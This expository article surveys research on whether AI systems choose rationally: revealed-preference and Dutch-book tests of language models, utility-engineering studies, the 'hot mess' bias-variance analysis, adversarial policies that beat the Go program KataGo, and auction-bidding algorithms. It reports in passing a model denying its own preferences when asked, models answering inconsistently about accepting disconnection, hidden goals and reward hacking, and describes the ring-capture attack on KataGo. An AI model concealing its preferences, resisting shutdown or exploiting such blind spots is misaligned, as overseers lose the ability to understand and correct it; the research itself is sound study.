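| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What the program buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 5 teas | $9 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 coffees, 2 teas | $9 |

In week 1 the program could have bought the second basket and had $3 left for more coffee or tea, so its choice suggests it prefers the first basket. In week 2 it could have bought the first basket with $3 to spare, which suggests the opposite. No utility function that rises with more coffee and tea can explain both purchases.

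The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind. Basket A is revealed preferred to basket B if the program bought A when it could have afforded B, or if a chain of such purchases links A to B. In that case, GARP requires that the program never buy B when A would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if they all maximise a single continuous, increasing utility function with non-increasing returns.

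Afriat also devised an efficiency index, which measures how serious the violations are. For a given fraction *e*, a purchase counts as revealing a preference only over baskets that cost no more than *e* times what the program spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the program spends $12 each time and the other basket costs $9, so the index is 0.75. Roughly, the program behaves as if it wastes up to a quarter of its money. An index of 1 means there are no violations, except possibly some in which two baskets cost exactly the same.

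A high score doesn't require sophisticated reasoning. A program that always spent half its money on each good would score 1, because this is the best policy for someone whose utility is the amount of coffee multiplied by the amount of tea.

### Testing beliefs and preferences together

A model could give coherent forecasts and buy groceries consistently but fail to use its beliefs when it makes decisions. The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito devised a joint test for this, called the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility. The tester offers tickets that pay out in different states of the world, varies the prices and the budget, and checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money can explain all the purchases.

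Suppose one ticket pays $3 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $3 if it stays dry. With a budget of $12, a program buys 5 rain tickets at $2 and 2 dry tickets at $1. With a budget of $120, it buys 20 rain tickets at $1 and 50 dry tickets at $2. These purchases satisfy GARP, since the program could not have afforded the second set of tickets with its first budget. But someone who doesn't enjoy risk buys more of the more expensive ticket only if they think it is more likely to pay. The first purchase implies that rain is more likely than dry weather and the second implies the reverse, even though the budget has no effect on the chance of rain.

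Andrews found no published use of this joint test on a language model. The closest work he cites is by Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for both probabilities and decisions and found that the stated probabilities did not fully explain the decisions.

### A near-perfect shopper, until the prices looked different

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply GARP to a language model, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different pairs of prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They repeated each set of 25 choices 100 times and gave similar tasks to 347 Americans. The table shows the average efficiency index.

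| Preferences tested | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, choosing from 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original version of the test, GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than people did. Passing by chance was unlikely, since 99.9 per cent of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated GARP. But GPT-3.5's scores fell sharply when Chen and colleagues changed the price format from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", even though the same baskets were available. Its scores also fell when it had to pick from a list of 11 baskets. People's scores fell too, but not by as much.

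Chen and colleagues also estimated which utility function best fitted the original choices. In all four areas, it gave the two goods nearly equal weight and had a curvature parameter of about one half. If the weights are equal and the parameter is exactly one half, the best policy is to divide the points in proportion to how many units of each good a point buys. If a point buys 0.8 units of one good and 0.2 of the other, the shopper should spend 80 points on the first and 20 on the second. A program that just copied the ratio of the two numbers in the prompt would therefore have behaved in much the same way as GPT-3.5, and rewording the prices would have changed the program's choices. GPT-3.5 may still have been weighing risk, delay and fairness.

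So a test can easily detect random choice but fail to distinguish preferences from a simple habit. Using only two goods also limits the test, because any longer cycle of preferences then contains two purchases that already contradict each other. Andrews recommends more goods and more varied budgets, which would tire people but would be easy to use with a language model.

The role a prompt gives a model can also affect how consistently it chooses. GPT-3.5's scores hardly changed when Chen and colleagues told it to act as a young child, an elderly person or a college graduate. But when Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave GPT professional roles such as economist and biotechnology expert, its compliance with GARP fell substantially, according to Andrews. Guler and colleagues (2025) found ChatGPT more consistent when they told it to act like an AI than when they gave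 it a human role. Professional roles may have a larger effect because a profession suggests a particular way to approach a problem, whereas an age or a level of education suggests less about how to divide 100 points.

Andrews advises researchers to keep the role fixed throughout each test, since an economist and a child have no reason to want the same things. He does count a contradiction between two wordings of the same problem as a failure. Even if each role has its own utility function, someone who wants to predict a model in ordinary use still needs to know which role a prompt will bring out.

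### Forecasts that a trader could exploit

Andrews and Sarkar applied the Dutch-book test to fifteen models. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events for 100 combinations of stock and date, with each question in a separate session, as if from a different user. A bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents.

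The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B dates from August 2025, and several newer models, including Claude Fable 5, were less coherent. Its lead may partly reflect the task, because Andrews and Sarkar tested only stock forecasts, and they don't claim that the ranking would hold on other tasks.

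Random variation explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five runs 95 per cent of the time. Small changes to the prompt mattered much more. The model became less coherent when the user mentioned drinking coffee that morning. Two of the most harmful additions were an expression of optimism and an uninformed guess that the probability was about 70 per cent. Presumably the guess pulled the probabilities of an event and its opposite towards the same number. Irrelevant details could multiply the guaranteed profit by ten. Adding a real news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent.

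When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions at once, however, the model's probabilities were almost fully coherent. A user who asks one question in a fresh session doesn't get this benefit, and a trader who collected answers from many sessions could still exploit the inconsistencies between them.

Forecasts about other subjects show similar problems. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, measures the guaranteed profit a trader could make from logically related forecasts, and counts a profit above a small threshold as a failure. Giving an event a 60 per cent chance and its opposite a 50 per cent chance just exceeds the threshold. Andrews reports that even models with extended reasoning often failed, and that more consistent models made more accurate forecasts. He also cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who constructed Dutch books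 and money pumps against language models and proposed correcting the models' answers afterwards. These results show that such losses are possible, but a model loses money only if somebody lets it trade at its stated probabilities.

### Ranking parrots and property rights

A model may have learned the arithmetic of prices and probabilities, so its choices about them may reveal little about its values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They drew up 500 descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They asked each question with the options in both orders and allowed only the answers A and B.

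They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Outcomes with similar utilities can therefore produce inconsistent answers, while outcomes with very different utilities rarely do.

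This model fitted larger language models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a circle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their results, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in language models and became more coherent as the models got larger.

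Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, challenged this conclusion. They pointed out that a utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting new ones. They took events from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and after several checks kept 100 of these "ladders". A model then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated events, 20 times per pair. If its preferences are coherent, a better version should win at least as often as a worse one.

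On average across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, only 59.5 per cent of the comparisons between a ladder and an event passed at every step. But the models could tell which version was better, because they picked it 97 per cent of the time when they saw two versions side by side.

The two sets of results are more compatible than they look. Each ladder has six steps, and a slip at any step counts as a failure. If slips were independent, a chance of about 8 per cent at each step would produce a pass rate of 59.5 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues also compared neighbouring versions of the same event, where mistakes are easiest to make. A random triple from 500 varied events will usually contain large differences in value. A language model may have a fairly stable ranking of very different outcomes but rank similar ones unreliably.

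Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from model size. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54 per cent for the larger Mini and 41 per cent for the full-sized model. With reasoning, these rates rose to 58, 74 and 59 per cent, but GLM-4.5's rate fell from 80 to 71 per cent. The topic also made a large difference. Models using reasoning averaged 89 per cent on questions about life and species but 39 per cent on questions about personal freedom.

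A model can also get a high pass rate by making the same choice in every version, because it then passes every step. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80 per cent, but its choices changed little as the events became more attractive, and it had the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically clear upward trend. A model whose choices do not change may have a preference too strong for any version to overturn, or it may have one of Thornley's preferential gaps, which persist when either option is slightly improved. Mazeika and colleagues could not easily detect such gaps because they required an answer of A or B, and they treated more decisive answers as a sign of completeness.

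Two other studies looked at narrower sets of choices. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave about forty models a series of ethical scenarios and found that at least one from each provider came close to maximising a utility function. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found mostly transitive preferences in ten versions of Meta's Llama models. The only violations came from versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or instructions. This doesn't show that fine-tuning makes models less coherent, since the least coherent model in the ladder test was a version of GLM-4.5 that hadn't been fine-tuned.

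What a model chooses in a questionnaire may also differ from what it does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, and compared the answers with their estimates of each model's utilities. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60 per cent of the time. This is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but predictions based on the estimated utilities would still often be wrong. The test also covered only what the models said they would do.

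### Reasoning, gambles and fear

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models directly against all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In several model families, the models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements, and that it is a mistake to use them in economic experiments that assume coherent preferences.

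They then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When offered a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched abruptly to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff was higher. For example, it would typically give up a guaranteed $5 for a 10 per cent chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. For small sums, its utility function was therefore close to the amount of money, although nobody had told it to maximise its winnings.

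Qwen3-4B behaved differently when it didn't know the odds, strongly preferring a gamble with a known 50 per cent chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. If an agent does this with an urn of red and black balls, whichever colour wins, it would have to think red and black were each less than 50 per cent likely, so no single set of probabilities could explain its choices. Andrews notes that some people may want a machine to be cautious in this way, and that other theories allow it, including one in which the agent considers a range of probabilities and prepares for the worst of them. A model that fails the standard test may therefore be consistently following a different theory.

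Tak and colleagues also tried to induce emotions in the models. Prompts that told a model to feel even mild fear stopped it from gambling at all. Adjusting the network's internal activity had smaller effects, which more closely resembled those of fear in people. Both methods lowered compliance with the axioms only modestly, so the prompt could change a model's preferences much more than it changed their consistency. An agent that never gambles can be perfectly rational, but a utility function estimated from a model's choices without the fear prompt will fail to predict its choices with it.

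### Is a utility function the right thing to look for?

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that predicts the next word is bound to make incoherent predictions and have intransitive preferences. This would rule out perfect rationality, but it doesn't establish how large the errors must be. Andrews and Sarkar found a hundredfold difference between models that all work by predicting words.

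Other critics, such as Tan and colleagues (2025, cited by Andrews), dispute that theories of rational choice are a suitable basis for describing language models at all. People who think that a model contains many possible characters also have reason for doubt, because different characters may answer different questions in a test. A researcher can assign the model a single character, but the model may not keep to it. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews evidence that models follow assigned roles inconsistently, especially when the role involves unusual preferences.

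The methods are also new, and Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) wrote that researchers still had no established guidelines for designing economic experiments on language models. The design matters because GPT-3.5 could look more rational than people or much less rational, depending on how the experimenter expressed prices.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, thinks that classifying agents as simply rational or irrational loses the most useful information, since every real agent satisfies the axioms only approximately. He proposes measuring how strongly an agent's choices respond to expected utility, with a parameter that works like β in the noisy-choice model. In simulations he could estimate this parameter well, but he could hardly separate the agent's beliefs from its utilities. Adding gambles with known odds, which should in principle separate the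 two, made almost no difference with realistic amounts of data. Researchers may therefore learn that a model chooses consistently long before they can identify its goals.

### Training models to be coherent

Andrews wants developers to use these tests in training as well as evaluation. They could generate thousands of artificial bets and budgets, collect a model's answers, and penalise it in proportion to the guaranteed profit L or to the gap between its efficiency index and 1. This would require no human ratings or records of actual outcomes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) takes up the idea and adds training experiments in which the opponent looking for profitable bets can also learn.

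There is some evidence that training can improve coherence. Andrews describes a study in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of real forecasts reduced contradictions between forecasts, although the researchers had not targeted those contradictions. In another study, fine-tuning on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP made a forecasting model substantially better at predicting what consumers would buy.

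Andrews accepts that a penalty for incoherence would be a poor objective by itself. A model could avoid the penalty by always spending half its budget on each good, or by assigning a probability of 1 to the same outcome every time. Developers would have to combine the penalty with training that rewards accurate forecasts and useful decisions.

Even if a model passes every test for good reasons, this shows only that some utility function fits its answers, and that function may not be the one its designer intended. Mazeika and colleagues calculated how GPT-4o traded off lives in different countries and found that it valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American ones. The exact ratio depends on the curve they fitted to the model's choices, but OpenAI presumably never specified any such ratio, and making the choices more consistent would not make them fairer. Mazeika and colleagues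 also note that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore also tried to change the utilities themselves, by retraining a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of people who deliberate on public questions. The retraining reduced the model's political bias, including in situations the training had not covered.

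## Does greater capability make behaviour more consistent?

Mazeika and colleagues found more coherent preferences in larger language models, while Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from size. Both groups studied preferences that models stated in questionnaires. Researchers can also give a capable system a task with a known right answer and check whether it makes the same mistake every time.

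Omohundro and Yudkowsky argued that the losses caused by inconsistent choices push capable agents towards maximising expected utility. If so, more capable agents should behave more consistently. When such an agent does something its designer didn't want, the most likely reason is that it has the wrong objective, which it will pursue reliably.

In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He argued that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a severe constraint on any system, and that the constraint gets harder to satisfy as the system becomes more complex. On this view, the failures of a very capable AI would look more like accidents than the results of a plan.

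*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a small survey that Sohl-Dickstein used to support the theory. Four volunteers listed 60 AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five volunteers then ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fits a single set of goals. Within each category, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

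This is weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged. The volunteers were scientists who knew him, and they disagreed widely about coherence. People may also mistake a clever creature's behaviour for aimlessness because its aims are harder to understand. And a less coherent agent can still be more effective. If an agent's ability rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction it directs to a common purpose falls from 90 to 50 per cent, its effective ability still rises from 9 to 50.

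### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the share of total error that comes from variance.

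The simplest case is a test that a program either passes, scoring 1, or fails, scoring 0. If it passes in 60 per cent of runs, its average error is 0.4. The squared bias is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so variance makes up 60 per cent of the error. For a single test, this share always equals the pass rate, which is also the chance that another run would succeed after a failure.

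Now suppose an engineer compares two warehouse robots over many tests.

| Robot | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50 per cent |
| Newer | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80 per cent |

The newer robot's total error is an eighth of the older one's and its variance is a fifth, so most people would call it much more consistent. But its bias has fallen faster than its variance, so its remaining errors count as more incoherent because variance makes up a larger share of them.

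Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. Across these tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about disconnection in almost every sample.

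Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. Larger Qwen3 models answered more accurately at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The share also tended to rise with size on the hardest questions in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models on the general-knowledge test.

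In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. They then started each network from 4,096 different points and measured where it ended up. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They suggest that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

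Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If the newer robot could average four attempts, its variance would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, and variance's share of the error would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. But averaging only works if the attempts don't change the situation, and a robot can't make four attempts at loading a lorry if the lorry leaves after the first. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced variance's share slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

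### What the share says about goals

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal. Critics objected that the share of error due to variance, rather than bias, is weak evidence about goals. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and an even smaller bias would count as almost entirely incoherent, although it hardly ever went wrong. The measure would also rate a broken program as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same wrong answer. Variation can also be deliberate, as when a good poker player plays the same cards differently to keep opponents from exploiting a predictable pattern.

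Another objection is that models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty may explain the main result. Hägele and colleagues anticipated this and compared, for each question, the runs with more reasoning than the median with those that had less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but variance made up much more of the error in the longer runs. A critic replied that, on some questions, a long argument may be able to plausibly reach more answers than a short one, whichever model is answering. The experiment therefore shows that long reasoning and inconsistent errors are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

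Sohl-Dickstein conceded that parts of the blog post announcing the results were sloppy, and the team revised it to make clear that they had measured only the mix of bias and variance in the errors. He defended the paper itself, saying that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but don't try to change this mix. He also argued that a hidden goal would show up in the measure as bias, because a model with one would consistently bring about an outcome its makers didn't want. He expects measured trends to predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do.

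The reply about hidden goals holds only if the test gives the model a chance to pursue the goal. The CoinRun agent's habit of running to the end of the level still led it to the coin as long as the coin was there. Even someone who carefully studied its errors on those levels would have learned nothing about what it would do once the coin moved.

The study also provides little evidence about agents with a badly specified objective. Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks matched what people wanted, since a multiple-choice question has a right answer. They worry that where an objective doesn't match, the errors it causes will dominate as other errors shrink. In their revised post, they therefore recommend focusing relatively more on reward hacking. So even on their account, a capable agent may fail very consistently if its designer specified the wrong objective.

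### Consistency in newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, and much stronger models have since come out. Nobody seems to have published a replication on newer models, but several studies from 2026 measure how much a model's behaviour varies between runs.

The evidence is mixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently, and that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports uneven reliability even on elementary questions. But in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents on a single benchmark, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent.

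Models with similar average scores can differ widely in consistency. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each of a set of difficult software tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6 per cent of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4 per cent. Opus solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 on all five attempts, while Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 on all five. Opus is the better choice for someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, but someone who gets only one attempt may prefer Astra.

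The same study shows that a stable average can hide inconsistency on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's scores on individual tasks varied more from run to run than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points, compared with 7.3 for Astra. But its score on the whole benchmark was the most stable, because good runs on some tasks cancelled out bad runs on others.

Long tasks make small inconsistencies matter more. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that larger models were more reliable at each step, but none was perfect on any non-trivial task. Average accuracy fell from 58 per cent of steps in the first third of long tasks to 44 per cent in the last, and agents rarely recovered from an error.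 A more capable agent can therefore be more consistent at each step but still hard to predict over a long task, especially if people give it longer tasks because it is more capable.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Go programs provide a cleaner test, because nobody disputes what they are supposed to do. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones, and one player's win is the other's loss. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years.

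KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to evaluate possible future positions, and it plays better when it examines more of them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to find out what the network would do in any position, but it couldn't see the network's parameters.

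The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained got KataGo to end the game early, while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. They then blocked this tactic with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and trained another adversary.

The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 36 of 50 games.

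This adversary played Go poorly, and human amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo only because KataGo badly misjudged these ring-shaped groups. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from records of the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

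### Attempts to defend it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with the ring attack already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. Using a slightly different version of the same attack, the adversary won 47 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

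In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after longer practice by KataGo, and also tested two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up a representation of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They trained a new attacker against each defence. In the table, the defending program examines 65,536 positions per move.

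| Defence | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with the ring attack | 56 per cent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42 per cent |
| A vision transformer | 78 per cent |

All three attackers used some version of the ring. A human player would find the versions about equally easy to handle, but programs that had learned to stop one often lost to the next. The vision transformer also lost, which suggests that the original type of network did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which the program's only opponent has the same weaknesses and so never exploits them.

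The defences did help. After the nine rounds, another new attacker won 81 per cent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work, reports a similar pattern in *Beyond the Board*. An attacker beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 positions per move and in 27 per cent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one attack that doesn't change took little computing. Finding new attacks to practise against took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

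These tests date from 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable the current version of KataGo is. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha). He had a two-stone head start, worth about 18.5 points at the beginning of the deciding game, and KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. In that game he avoided fights and built up territory steadily, apparently without using the ring trick. Because of the handicap, the result doesn't show that he is KataGo's equal, but few people in the Go world had expected him to win.

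### From average results to the worst case

KataGo's defeats don't fit either prediction about capable agents very well. When it won only 2.7 per cent of games against the adversary, variance made up only 2.7 per cent of its error, by the formula for a test with two outcomes, so its failures were highly consistent. KataGo was pursuing the right goal, since its training rewarded winning and it played to win, but it had a false belief about which groups of stones were safe. A large bias can therefore come from an error in an agent's world model as well as from an unwanted objective.

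The case also supports Bales's point that an agent gains nothing from guarding against exploitation that nobody attempts. KataGo's training penalised every defeat, but for years no opponent exploited this mistake, so KataGo lost nothing by making it.

A high average score doesn't rule out such mistakes. Suppose the warehouse robot normally delivers 8.4 parcels an hour, but one arrangement of pallets makes it freeze for an hour. If that arrangement normally occurs once in 10,000 hours, it lowers the average by only 0.00084 parcels an hour, and the manager will probably never notice. But a saboteur who discovers it can set up the pallets that way every hour, and the robot will deliver nothing. The average weights each situation by how often it normally occurs, so it doesn't predict how the robot will perform when an adversary chooses the situation.

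Average performance is therefore good evidence of how an agent will do in conditions like those of the test, but not of how it will do against someone who can study it for weaknesses. For the two-player poker program Cepheus, researchers could calculate how much the best possible opponent would win. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many for this calculation, so researchers can only train adversaries to attack the program. Each adversary that succeeds shows that the program's worst case is at least that bad. A failed attack proves much less, because KataGo could reliably beat the original adversary and still lose to the next one.

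## Do pricing and bidding algorithms behave as equilibrium theory predicts?

Markets are one of the best places to test the rational model, even though two sellers can both gain if prices rise, while only one Go player can win. Owners usually tell a pricing program to maximise profit, and they may tell a bidding program to get as many clicks as possible within a budget. Competitors also profit from a program's mistakes, so any pressure towards rational behaviour ought to be strong. To predict what several rational programs will do together, economists look for an equilibrium, in which no program can gain by changing only its own strategy.

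### Two hauliers, two equilibria

Suppose two hauliers compete to carry 12 parcels a day, and each parcel costs $1 to carry. Each haulier can charge $4 or $3 a parcel. Customers choose the cheaper haulier, or split evenly if the prices are the same. The table shows one haulier's daily profit.

| | Rival charges $4 | Rival charges $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $4 | $18 | 0 |
| Charge $3 | $24 | $12 |

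If they compete for only one day, each does better by charging $3, whatever the other charges. They earn $12 each, although they would have earned $18 each if both had charged the higher price.

If the hauliers compete every day with no end in sight, always charging $3 is still an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, each charges $4 until the other undercuts, and $3 for ever afterwards. Suppose each haulier values a dollar earned tomorrow at 90 cents today. Staying at $4 earns $18 a day, which is worth 18 / (1 − 0.9) = $180. Undercutting earns $24 on the first day and $12 on every later day, which is worth 24 + 0.9 × 12 / (1 − 0.9) = $132, so neither haulier undercuts.

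The hauliers are perfectly rational in both equilibria. Someone who knew their objectives, costs and discount rates still couldn't say whether customers would pay $3 or $4, because the price depends on what each haulier expects the other to do. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that repeated-game theory shows which outcomes rational players can sustain, but not which of them a particular learning process will reach.

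### Bidding wars for search advertisements

Economists got an early chance to watch bidding programs compete for real money in search advertising, where advertisers bid to appear beside the results for particular search terms. In 1997 the company later known as Overture began to rank advertisements by bid and charge each advertiser its own bid for every click.

In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) explain why these rules were unstable. Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to advertiser A and 80 cents to advertiser B. If A bids 60 cents, B bids 61 and takes the top place. A can't profitably beat this, so it drops to the minimum bid of 5 cents, which still gets second place. B then drops to 6 cents, A bids 7, and they keep outbidding each other by a penny until A drops back to the minimum. Whatever the two bids are, at least one advertiser would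 do better by changing its bid.

Many advertisers left bidding to software. An advertiser using Overture's "autobidder" entered the most it would pay, and the program raised the bid in one-cent steps to get the best available place and lowered it whenever a smaller bid would keep that place. Edelman and Ostrovsky examined bids in 1,000 of Overture's top markets from June 2002 to June 2003. In most of them, for most of the time, bids rose gradually and then fell suddenly. The rational model explains this pattern well, although the programs behind it followed very simple rules.

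The bidding wars were wasteful, because the advertiser who valued the top place most held it only about half the time. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated that a strategy-proof auction, in which honest bidding is always the best strategy, would have raised Overture's revenue from popular search terms by at least 7 per cent, but lowered revenue from the average term in their data by about a third. They think both revenue estimates are too low, because they took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as the value of a click, and a click may have been worth more than that.

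In February 2002, Google introduced different rules, under which each advertiser paid just enough to beat the bid below its own. The auction itself now trimmed winning bids, as the autobidder had done. Overture soon adopted the same system. It resembles the Vickrey auction, but *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) showed that bidding one's true value is not always the best strategy when more than one place is for sale. Suppose the top place gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 199. An advertiser who values a click at $10 faces rivals who bid $4 and $2.

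- If it bids $10, it gets the top place at $4 a click and gains 200 × (10 − 4) = $1,200 an hour.
- If it bids $3, it gets the second place at $2 a click and gains 199 × (10 − 2) = $1,592 an hour.

These auctions can also have several equilibria. Suppose instead that the second place gets only 100 clicks an hour, and that a click is worth $10, $4 and $2 to the three advertisers. If they all bid what a click is worth to them, nobody gains by changing their bid, and the search engine earns 200 × 4 + 100 × 2 = $1,000 an hour. The same is true if the middle advertiser bids $3 instead, except that the search engine earns only $800. Edelman and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by considering only equilibria in which no advertiser would want to swap places and prices with the one just above. They proved that in any such equilibrium the search engine earns at least as much as it would from a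 strategy-proof auction, which would earn $800 in this example. Borgers, Cox and colleagues, in *Equilibrium bids in sponsored search auctions*, also found that Overture's 2004 auction had many equilibria under quite general assumptions.

Edelman and colleagues report that Varian compared the narrower theory with Google's data in 2006 and found that it described the basic properties of prices reasonably accurately. Advertisers also do not need to be perfectly rational to reach the predicted bids. *On Best-Response Bidding in GSP Auctions* (2008) studied a rule called Balanced Bidding, in which each advertiser picks one of the best bids, assuming that everyone else will repeat their last bid. If all advertisers follow this rule, their bids are certain to converge to the kind of equilibrium that Edelman and colleagues described.

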